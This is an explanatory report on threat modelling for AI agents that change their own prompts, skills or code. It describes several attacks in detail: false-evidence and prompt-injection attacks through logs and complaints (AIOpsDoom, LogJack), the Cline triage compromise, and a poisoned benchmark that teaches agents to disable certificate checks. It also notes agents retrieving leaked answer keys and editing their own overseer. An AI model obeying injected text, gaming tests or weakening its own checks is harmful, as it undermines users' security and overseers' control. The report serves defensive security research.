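# Threat modelling for AI systems that propose changes to themselves

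## How an AI system comes to change itself

A self-modifying AI system is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses records of its past runs to change how it behaves in later ones. It may rewrite its instructions, store a new procedure, edit the code that runs it, or retrain the model. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance what in a system needs protection, who or what could damage it and how, and what defences are in place. Analysts of ordinary software can usually assume that a program's code stays the same until its developers change it. They can't assume this of a self-modifying system, because text it processes in one run may become part of the system by a later one.

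In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, running each changed version on a benchmark and scoring it. Most current systems work this way. This matters for security because anyone can check a proof from its premises, whereas test evidence comes from logs, tasks and scores, any of which an outsider may have influenced.

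### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent that can work through a long task and act on files or websites. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, memory, sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code), permission boundaries and feedback channels among the harness's parts. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions, from the loop that determines when to stop to the infrastructure that enforces permissions and keeps logs. The harness therefore provides much of the agent's capability and also enforces many of the limits on it.

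The self-modification loop has six stages. Designers name them differently and sometimes fold two together.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Tasks and the system's attempts at them | Transcripts, tool calls, test results, complaints |
| Diagnose | Records, mainly of failed runs | A written account of why the runs failed |
| Propose | The diagnosis and the current prompts, skills or code | A specific change, not yet in effect |
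| Evaluate | A changed copy of the system and a set of tasks | Scores to compare with the current version's |
| Approve | The scores, the change, perhaps reviewers' comments | A decision to accept or reject |
| Commit | An accepted change | A new version, whose runs supply the next records |

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a fixed model improve the harness around it and keeps the stages fairly distinct. The model first attempts a set of tasks, and each attempt leaves a record of the task, the full trace of messages and tool calls, the output, and a pass or fail. The evaluation system then gives every failure a three-part signature: what the checker finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism behind that behaviour. If two runs time out, one because the agent kept repeating a command that didn't work and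 the other because it never stopped exploring, they get different signatures because they need different repairs. Failures with identical signatures form a cluster, and the clusters that are common and look fixable go to the top of an evidence bundle.

The same model now acts as proposer. It reads the bundle, along with a list of passing behaviours to preserve and a summary of earlier attempts, and writes several distinct edits. Each edit comes with an audit record listing the failure it targets, the part of the harness it touches, its intended effect and what it might break.

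Approval is a formula. Let $\Delta_{in}$ be the change in pass rate on the tasks whose traces fed the diagnosis, and $\Delta_{ho}$ the change on a second set whose traces the proposer never sees. The system accepts an edit if

$$\Delta_{in} \ge 0, \quad \Delta_{ho} \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \max(\Delta_{in}, \Delta_{ho}) > 0.$$

The system accepts an edit if it raises the number of tasks passed on either set without lowering the number on the other. It merges the accepted edits into the next harness and logs the rest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the loop raised one model's pass rate on the second set from 40.5% to 61.9%, and pass rates rose on both sets in all nine pairings of model and benchmark tested. But the rule depends only on pass rates, not on what an edit does. The second set is also not an independent final test, because its scores help decide which edits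 are accepted in each round. Wei and colleagues point out that their own statistical guarantee for accepting a change requires independence, which this reuse removes.

### What a system can change

The parts open to change fall into four kinds, and they differ in how easily a person can read a change and undo it.

Changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the hardest to inspect and to reverse. Nobody can read a weight update and see what it taught the model, and Wei and colleagues note that tracing a difference in behaviour between two saved copies can take controlled experiments. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, add that operators cannot roll back a weight change precisely. They can restore an older copy of the whole model, but they then lose every good change made since.

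Prompts and memory are plain text, so a reviewer can read an entry, compare it with the previous version and delete it. But a memory may grow to thousands of entries, too many to review easily, and which of them matter depends on what the system retrieves.

Skills and tools are stored procedures that the agent can reuse. A skill written as prose works much like a prompt, while one written as code adds to what the agent can do. A programmer can review the code and remove it, at least while little else relies on it. Lin and colleagues argue that removal gets harder in practice because useful tools tend to stay in the library through later generations, even if they are dangerous.

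Harness code is as readable as any other program, and version control can restore the old file exactly, but the effects of an edit are harder to foresee than the text suggests. A small edit to how the harness schedules work or assembles the model's input can change the behaviour of parts that nobody touched. An edit to logging or permissions also alters what a reviewer would rely on to notice a problem.

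Developers report gains from several of these methods. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes three systems that improved their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repair tasks in real Python projects. One went from 68.4% to 77.8% by refining its memory, another from 70.6% to 75.4% by making tools, and a third from 9.4% to 22.4% by training its model. The starting scores are too far apart to rank the methods by these figures.

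### The update rule

Lin and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the state of the whole system at step $t$. It has four components: the model's parameters, the text that conditions it (prompts, memory, examples), its tools and skills, and its architecture, meaning the executable workflow that connects the other three. The trajectory $\tau_t$ is what happened during the step: observations, actions and outcomes. The feedback $r_t$ may be a number, a written critique or the environment's response. The function $f$ produces the next state from the current state, trajectory and feedback. In the loop, the recording stage supplies $\tau_t$ and $r_t$, and the other five stages make up $f$.

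Someone who cannot access the system's files or $\theta_t$ may still influence $\theta_{t+1}$ through $\tau_t$, by writing a web page the agent reads, or through $r_t$, by filing a complaint.

Part of $f$ may itself belong to the state. If the prompt that governs diagnosis sits in a file the system may edit, for example, the rule becomes $\theta_{t+1} = f_{\theta_t}(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t)$, and the procedure can differ at every step. A change to that prompt may leave current task scores unchanged but skew every later diagnosis. An audit of the procedure also goes out of date, because the audited version may not be the one that handles the next change. The system can also optimise any safety check stored inside $\theta$. Lin and colleagues call this the "optimizer–optimizee collapse" and conclude that a self-evolving agent has no immutable anchor. This is true of a system whose entire $f$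 is editable, but designers seldom allow that, and much of an actual system's security depends on which parts of $f$ they keep outside the editable state.

Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if it meets three criteria. Some signal of success must direct its changes, which rules out a memory that simply stores every conversation. The changes must persist across sessions. The agent itself must decide when and what to change, without a person approving each step. Wei and colleagues also require feedback and persistence, but they allow a person to approve every revision. Their wider definition is more useful for threat modelling because a person who approves changes is a defence that an attacker may try to get past, and the narrower definition would leave that defence out of the analysis. Wei and colleagues also distinguish "self-evolution", the process of change, from "self-improvement",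 a gain that somebody has established by comparison, so a system can evolve for months without improving.

### Three research systems

Much of the experimental work on attacks uses three coding agents. All three edit the software around the model and leave its weights unchanged.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. It keeps an archive of every viable version. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. It then analyses the parent's benchmark logs and proposes the next feature, which the parent implements in its own code to produce a child. The child first attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

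The system has no approval stage in the usual sense. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, and its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. The best agent's lineage includes two drops in score. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, performance rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agent cannot modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this earlier design the agent also cannot modify the mechanism that turns logs into proposals.

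Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, took a more direct route. Their system, SICA, always hands the job to the best agent so far, which looks through the archive, picks an improvement and edits its own full codebase. "Best" means the highest utility:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{cost}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{time}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right),$$

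with half the value gone if the agent runs out of time. Saving two dollars per problem is worth as much as ten percentage points of benchmark score. No term measures security. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, the agent went from 17% to a best of 53% on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, though not smoothly: the version just before the best one scored 27%.

SICA also has an overseer, a second language model that runs every 30 seconds, looks for loops or drift from the task, and can cancel a run. The agent can edit the overseer along with everything else. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports attacks on all three systems using poisoned benchmarks. It also describes a further check in SICA, in which a committee of three differently prompted language models reviews each proposed change before the system implements it.

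Hyperagents descends from the Darwin Gödel Machine and makes more of $f$ editable. One program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's opening instruction is a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. In the main experiments Zhang and colleagues kept two things fixed, the evaluation and the choice of parents. The chance that version $i$ becomes a parent is proportional to

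$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{mid})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ the average of the three best scores and $n_i$ its number of working children. Say the three best average 0.5. A version that scores 0.5 and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless version that scores 0.2 gets about 0.05. Once the better one has nine working children, its weight has also fallen to 0.05. A version that nobody would choose to deploy can thus still pass on its code.

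Hyperagents evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then moved to grading Olympiad-level mathematics. When both the meta agent and the task agent were transferred, the best agent produced in 50 rounds scored 0.63. Transferring the meta agent alone gave 0.62, and the task agent alone 0.10, with a wide margin of error. Most of what transferred was skill at making modifications. A flaw in the meta agent could presumably transfer too, though the experiment did not test for one.

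The coding scores of the two 2025 systems look modest now. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later result of 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, with a different model.

### How far developers have come

Commercial practice has moved in the same direction, though people still approve the changes. Roesner and Kohno note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes a substantial part of its own later versions and that humans review the result. This alone does not make a closed loop, because a company can let a model write most of its code and still decide what to change and what to ship.

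### Adversaries and accidents

Security analysts call anything worth protecting an asset. In a self-modifying system, the assets include the users' code and data, and the system's own prompts, skills, tests and logs, because damage to these affects later versions. An adversary is a person or organisation that tries to harm an asset. A threat model lists the assets, the adversaries with their goals and powers, the ways they could attack, and the defences.

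In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, the adversary wants a coding agent to write insecure code in future, ordinary tasks. The adversary completely controls a benchmark, including how it awards points, and might publish it for an unsuspecting developer to adopt, but cannot alter the original agent, its harness or the underlying model. Because of these limits, when Roesner and Kohno had to change one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's internal prompts to make an attack work, they said that the step fell outside their threat model.

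A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as when text from a public website enters an agent's working memory. AI systems that propose changes to themselves have a unique trust boundary, called the self-modification boundary, between the changes they may propose and the changes that can take effect. Evaluation and approval control which changes cross it.

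A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then treats as an instruction. Poisoning means supplying data, tasks or tools that make a system learn or store harmful behaviour. In an agent that never changes, an injection usually ends with the session. In a self-modifying agent, the same text can pass from a log into a diagnosis and then into a stored skill, where it becomes poisoning.

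Some failures involve no adversary. While preparing their attack on Hyperagents, Roesner and Kohno found that the containers for Polyglot-style tasks still held the hidden tests and reference solutions in their version history. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved and used them. The leak would have rewarded any version of the system that was better at finding answer keys, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had the same fault. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem and the proposed fix, which strips out the history. Checking who supplied an input does not prevent accidental leaks, so a threat model has to list them as well as attacks. An adversary could also discover such a leak first and exploit it.

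### A nightly coding assistant

In a hypothetical example, a software company gives its customers a coding assistant that reads their repositories, runs commands and suggests changes. The model comes from an outside supplier, and its weights never change. The company controls the assistant's prompt, a library of skills and the harness code.

During the day, the assistant saves a transcript of every run, along with test results and any user complaints. At night, a scheduled job collects the failed runs and complaints. The assistant reads them, writes a diagnosis and proposes changes, such as a new line in the prompt, a skill for a build tool it repeatedly fails to use, or a patch to the harness code that retries failed commands. The job applies each proposal to a copy of the assistant and runs the copy on a standard set of coding tasks. Changes to prompts and skills take effect automatically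 if the scores do not fall. The job holds changes to harness code until an engineer reviews the patch, diagnosis and scores in the morning.

This whole arrangement is self-evolving by Wei and colleagues' definition, but only its automatic half meets Lin and colleagues' third criterion for self-evolution. Either way, the overnight work uses material that outsiders helped to write. Users write the complaints, and the transcripts include text from repositories, software packages and web pages that nobody at the company has read.

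## False evidence that leads to a wrong diagnosis

Diagnosis depends on records, and outsiders write part of those records. Most software logs an error with the input that caused it, because an engineer needs both to find the fault. If someone tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, or requests a missing page, the name or page address goes into the log. A page request often also adds text that the visitor's browser sends about itself. Cloud providers rightly copy such fields word for word, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) concludes that any log a language model reads is therefore an untrusted input. User complaints and issue reports are even more exposed, because outsiders write all of their text.

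The nightly coding assistant diagnoses its failures from this kind of material, which can cause harm even when it isn't malicious. A later section covers a case in which an ordinary complaint led an agent to replace its own model.

### From a web request to a recommended fix

The most complete demonstration comes from IT operations, where companies use language-model agents to diagnose and repair failed services. These agents work from telemetry, which consists of the logs, performance measurements and request traces that a system produces as it runs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents AIOpsDoom, an automated attack on these agents. The attacker knows nothing about the target's internals and can do only what any visitor to its website can do.

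In one run, the target was SocialNet, a test application that imitates a social network, with an agent running on GPT-4o. The attack program explored the site to find every place that accepts input. It then sent requests that were bound to fail, with the same text in each field it could alter. The text gave a false explanation (the web server was too old for the site's encryption settings) and a matching repair (upgrade the server from a software source the attacker had chosen).

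One request was to follow another user, with this text in place of the username. No such user existed, so the application logged an error that included the full text. The many failed requests also set off an alert, which started the agent. The agent checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use, then opened the web server's logs at its fifth step. It reported the outdated server as the root cause and recommended the attacker's upgrade.

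The report also contained the exact version number of the server software, which the agent had looked up itself. Pasquini and colleagues often saw agents add true details like this to the attacker's explanation. A reviewer who checks the version number will find it correct, and may then trust the rest of the diagnosis more.

The attack succeeded in about 90% of 180 trials, which covered three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. A trial counted as a success if a language model judged that the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes in these judgments. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application where outsiders could write only into web addresses, whose encoding garbled the text. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, but still succeeded in 84% of GPT-4.1 trials. Pasquini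 and colleagues also tested an agent that runs on a schedule with no alert, much like the coding assistant's nightly job. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 of these runs, even though they used the agent and model on which it had previously worked least often.

### Embedded instructions and false evidence

An outsider can mislead a model's diagnosis by embedding an instruction (prompt injection) or by supplying false evidence from which the model draws the harmful conclusion itself.

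Suppose an attacker wants the coding assistant to stop verifying the security certificates of sites it downloads from. The attacker could embed an instruction to do so in a repository. The attacker could also plant false evidence, either by publishing a package whose build fails with a message naming the certificate check as the cause, or by filing twenty complaints about downloads that time out whenever the check is on. This evidence contains no instructions, but it leads the assistant to conclude that the check is too strict and propose relaxing it.

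Prompt injection filters are trained on examples of text that gives a model commands. A false error message, such as one reporting that a download timed out, has the same form as a true one, so a filter cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors over their attacks. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. When they kept the harmful repair but replaced the false explanation with ten standard injection phrases, every attack failed. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of those runs and ignored the text in most of the others.

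AIOpsDoom's text falls between the two kinds of attack because it gives a false cause but also names the repair. A filter that removed every recommended action from the logs would stop it. Pasquini and colleagues did not test false evidence without a recommended action, but their failed runs hint that it could influence a diagnosis. When the agent ignored an injection phrase, it usually diagnosed the flood of web errors and proposed a remedy for them, although the attacker's requests had caused the errors and the applications had no fault. The attacker had therefore determined what the agent diagnosed but not what it recommended, and Pasquini and colleagues counted these runs as failed attacks.

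### LogJack

Filters can also miss explicit commands when they appear inside a log. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as cloud debugging agents in April 2026. Its 42 payloads, of which 32 are attacks and 10 are harmless controls, cover five types of Amazon cloud record: application logs (17 payloads), error reports (8), automated build output (8), logs from short-lived functions (6) and account activity records (3). The attacks try to make the agent widen access rights, leak data, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code. Some are blunt, some cite invented document numbers to imitate company procedure, and some split a command across several lines.

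Shah ran every attack five times on each model under each of three prompts, for 160 trials per prompt. The active prompt told the agent that it could investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt told it to report its findings and not fix anything, and a third prompt told it to carry out any fix it identified. The test software intercepted all commands, so none of them ran. Shah counted a hijack when the model's first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word.

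| Model | Hijacked, active prompt | Any dangerous command, active | Dangerous command on harmless controls, active | Hijacked, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
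| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on the harmless control logs as on the poisoned ones, so the attacks may account for little of its 15.6% rate. Claude Sonnet issued none on the control logs, so the attacks probably did influence its 19.4% rate, even though it never copied an injected command. Some of the control logs were reports of resolved incidents that listed repairs already made. Llama's 44% suggests that it may repeat such repairs, and a model that does so can cause damage without an attacker.

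Models that detected an attack did not always resist it. Sonnet detected the injection in 115 of 160 active trials but issued dangerous commands in 31. Gemini identified one command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but issued the rest, which altered a production setting. GPT-4o resisted a blunt override in five of five trials but obeyed a command citing a made-up procedure number in five of five.

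The commercial guardrails did worse than the models. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and raised a false alarm on a control. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail does not inspect the text that tools return, so it could not catch any. All the guardrails recognised the same payloads once Shah removed the log text around them. According to Shah, timestamps, service names and error codes make a command look like part of routine operations. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that guardrail bypasses fall outside its reward programme.

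Shah wrote the payloads by hand, sorted the commands with patterns that nobody had validated, and tested no production agents. The passive results may also understate the risk to a self-modifying system, whose diagnosis stage normally writes a report and repairs nothing. Shah counted only commands, so a model could score 0% and still copy the attacker's fix into its report, which the proposal stage would then read.

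### Poisoned security logs

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) measured what GPT-4o mini wrote when it acted as a security analyst. The model processed 200 synthetic log entries per condition, 120 of which recorded real types of attack, such as attempts to break into a database. Pandey and Bhujang added one of four kinds of text to each of the 120: a command to ignore earlier instructions, a note that claimed to come from senior security staff, forged formatting that made the log seem to end with a harmless verdict, or a command that looked like encoded data. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

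They compared no defence with three simple ones. The weakest of the three wrapped each log field in a named tag and told the model that field contents were untrusted data. The other two kept the tags and added either a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers. Commands to ignore instructions never changed a label and affected at most 15% of summaries, and the fake encoding never worked. The other two attacks succeeded at these rates:

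| Task | Added text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Forged formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
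| Recommend | Forged formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summarising is the closest of the three tasks to diagnosis, and it was the easiest to corrupt when there were no defences. With forged formatting and no defence, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or included a conclusion that no action was needed. None contained an explicit "benign" label, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed them all.

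The experiment used one model and artificial logs, and the margin of error is seven to nine percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that commands to ignore instructions would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the real model missed none. Teams should therefore test their defences on the model they use.

### What carries over to self-diagnosis

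These agents all diagnosed other systems (a web application, a cloud account or a network under attack), and none changed its own prompts, skills or code. But an agent that changes itself would reach a diagnosis in the same way, by reading a record that includes an outsider's words and writing an account of the cause. There is no obvious reason to expect filters that miss false explanations in a server log to do better with an agent's transcripts.

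AIOpsDoom's success rates do not carry over to a self-modification loop. The attack succeeded as soon as the agent recommended the wrong repair, but in a self-modification loop the change must still pass evaluation and approval. The protection this gives depends on what the evaluation measures. A change that relaxed the coding assistant's certificate check would probably not lower its scores on coding tasks. If the change were to the assistant's prompt or skills, it would then take effect with no engineer involved.

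An attacker also has to get the false evidence chosen for diagnosis. Self-Harness puts common failures first, so one strange log entry might never reach its proposer, but an attacker who could cause the same failure many times would benefit from the ranking. Self-Harness took its tasks from benchmarks, which are also evidence for diagnosis. The next section covers attacks through benchmarks.

Self-diagnosis is difficult even when the records are accurate. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best of three initial methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. A model that cannot find the real cause has little basis for rejecting a false one supplied to it.

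### The Cline compromise

The closest documented incident involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up Claude to analyse and answer issues that users posted on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Two first-hand accounts describe what followed: *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, and *Post-mortem*, by Saoud Rizwan (2026) of Cline.

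Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue on Cline's repository. The automated job pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message about a missing tool, and each time he tried it, Claude installed the package named in the title. He ran these tests on a copy of the repository and later said, according to the AI Incident Database, that he did no overt testing on the original.

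The triage job could not change Cline's source code and had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache of reusable build files with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the triage job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and expose its credentials, which also worked for the main releases.

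Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, received no answer to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry through which it distributes its command-line tool. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version 2.3.0. It added only a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users had not asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Rizwan reports that the tool's main program was identical to the previous release and that the attacker did not compromise the source code or the extensions for code editors.

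Both accounts agree on the flaw, the surviving token and the unauthorised release, but neither establishes that the attacker got in through an issue. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the triage job the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Rizwan explains how the attack could have worked but does not identify a malicious issue.

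The Cline incident matters for self-modifying systems, although Cline's triage agent did not propose changes to itself and Khan's title was an embedded instruction rather than evidence that produced a wrong diagnosis. An agent that read public reports could reach the process that built and released an AI product, through a cache that the product's developers had not treated as a trust boundary. The coding assistant would have the same flaw if the job that reads complaints shared a cache, disk or password with the job that commits changes. Cline has since removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell.

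### Removing or labelling outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the defender runs the attack program against their own application with a harmless marker in place of the false explanation, then searches all the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a pattern that recognises the log entry and isolates the field, and automatic checks confirm that the pattern works. The shield then replaces whatever appears in the field with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors.

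None of the earlier attacks succeeded with the shield in place. The shield had little effect on ordinary work. On 12 fault-finding tasks, run three times each, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 without it. However, the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and did not adapt the attack to the shield. Nobody appears to have published an independent test since. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the shield could miss a field that the search had not found or an entry with no regular structure, and that it does not protect against poisoned tools.

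AIOpsShield relies on three properties of telemetry. An application produces a fixed set of log formats, the formats have a regular structure, and user-supplied text is rarely needed to find a fault. A coding agent's transcripts have none of these properties. A customer's broken build script or written complaint is often the evidence itself, and replacing it with a label would leave nothing to diagnose. The method is better suited to the harness's own records, such as exit codes, timeouts and tool names. Even there, it only removes text, so an attacker who causes real failures can still mislead the diagnosis.

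Where the text has to stay, the harness can mark it as untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang did this with tagged fields, which cut forged authority from 68% to 15% when the model labelled entries. The tags reduced forged formatting less, from 96% to 75% in summaries and barely at all in recommendations.

Unlike a tag, a provenance label stays with a piece of text as it moves from log to diagnosis to proposal, and software outside the model can act on it. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness must write these labels, since a model may misreport what it read. An outsider can also forge them. In a study Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

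If each diagnosis summarises forty transcripts and takes the label of the least trusted one, almost every diagnosis will count as untrusted, and a rule that blocks untrusted diagnoses will block nearly all improvement. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim. The same labels matter when an agent stores lessons for later use. They allow rules such as "no change to a security setting may rest on outsiders' evidence alone", although they cannot establish whether a claim is true.

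### Reproducing the failure and logging each stage

The most direct defence against false evidence is to check whether the failure is real. Before the assistant diagnoses anything, the nightly job could repeat the failed task in a clean environment, using a repository the company wrote itself. If the failure does not recur, the job leaves the complaint or transcript out of the diagnosis. In the SocialNet attack, a few requests for pages that existed would have shown that the server worked.

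Reproducing a failure can confirm the symptom even when the diagnosis is wrong. A malicious package will fail to build every time, with an error message that gives the certificate check as the cause. The job therefore also has to test the proposed cause by changing only that. If the build still fails with the check switched off, the explanation is false. An attacker could write a package that detects the check and fails only when it is on, which is a good reason to run the test on software from another source. None of the experiments above measured how many attacks reproduction would stop, and requiring it would discard some genuine intermittent faults.

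A system can also split diagnosis into stages and have the harness save the result of each stage before the next begins. The model might first list what happened, citing the record behind each item. It would then suggest several possible causes, including at least one in which the fault lies in the input rather than the system, and test each cause before drawing a conclusion. A reviewer could trace the SocialNet diagnosis through such a log and find that the theory about an old server was based on the contents of a username field. No published experiment described here has tried staged diagnosis against poisoned evidence, and the stages offer weak protection if the same model rereads the same poisoned text at each one.

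Stages also depend on how well models cite their evidence, which they so far do poorly. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on investigations of network intrusions and required references to specific log records. On average, the models had retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions they could have established, but their citations supported only 25.0%. A rule that rejects any diagnosis without adequate citations would therefore discard many correct ones. This is often acceptable for a self-modifying system, since a missed improvement can wait until the next night.

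The system's records need protection from its own changes. In *APTInvestBench*, restricting the logs to those from individual computers lowered the share of supported actions by only 1.6 percentage points, but 35.5% of the actions that models had previously supported lost their support. The overall share fell so little because the models supported other actions instead. An assistant that edits its own logging could cause a similar loss with hardly any change in its overall score. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes one kind of signal at a time from an agent's records, including provenance, and measures which diagnoses remain possible. A developer could run the same test on the coding assistant to look for such losses in advance, and put the fields that matter most in files the assistant cannot edit.

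## Poisoned benchmarks that lead to harmful proposals

A benchmark gives a self-modifying system failures to diagnose and scores for judging the repairs, so someone who writes the benchmark can influence both the diagnosis and the evaluation. An outsider who plants a false explanation in a server log influences only the diagnosis, and the resulting change still has to pass an evaluation that the outsider doesn't control. In September 2026 Roesner and Kohno published what they believe is the first systematic, end-to-end test of a poisoned benchmark attack, against the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents.

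The starting agent is clean, and the attacker controls only the benchmark, which could be an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent often write a particular security flaw into their solutions to neutral tasks, which neither require nor suggest the flaw. A benchmark that openly rewarded the flaw would be easy to detect, so Roesner and Kohno looked for tasks where the flaw would look like a legitimate part of the solution.

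### The certificate-checking attack

When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, the site presents a certificate, and the program checks that a trusted authority has signed it. Without this check, someone who controls part of the network can pose as the site and read or alter the traffic. Developers sometimes have a good reason to turn the check off. For example, internal test servers often use self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has signed, so a program cannot connect to them with the check on.

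The benchmark, CertCheck, has five Python exercises, each requiring a function that fetches something from a web address. The agent sees a description and an empty function, while the tests and reference solution stay hidden until scoring. Every test server uses a self-signed certificate, which the descriptions don't mention. A clean version has the same exercises, but its servers use trusted certificates.

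The attack passes through the self-modification loop in these steps:

1. The agent writes a safe function, as its model normally would. The function refuses the connection, fails the test and leaves a certificate error in the record.
2. The diagnosis names certificate verification as the obstacle.
3. The system proposes a change that makes the agent switch verification off.
4. The changed copy passes more tests, so its score rises and later versions descend from it.
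5. A user asks for a function that reads a page from an ordinary public site with a valid certificate, and the agent writes one that doesn't check it.

AIOpsDoom, the attack on IT operations agents, depended on an invented story about an outdated server, but the evidence in CertCheck is true. Verification caused the failures, and switching it off stopped them. A developer who reproduced each failure and tested the cause in isolation would confirm the diagnosis, unless they also tried servers from another source. The agent's mistake is applying a fix to every server when it suits only those in the benchmark.

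### Results on the three systems

Roesner and Kohno first repaired the answer-key leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. They then ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 12 generations and the other systems for four or five. From each run, they took the highest-scoring agent that still carried the relevant change and had it solve ten neutral tasks three times each. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two with freely available weights, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table shows how many solutions from each run switched the check off. A dash means there was no clean run.

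| System | Model | Poisoned runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | – |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30, 30/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30, 0/30 | 0/30, 0/30 |
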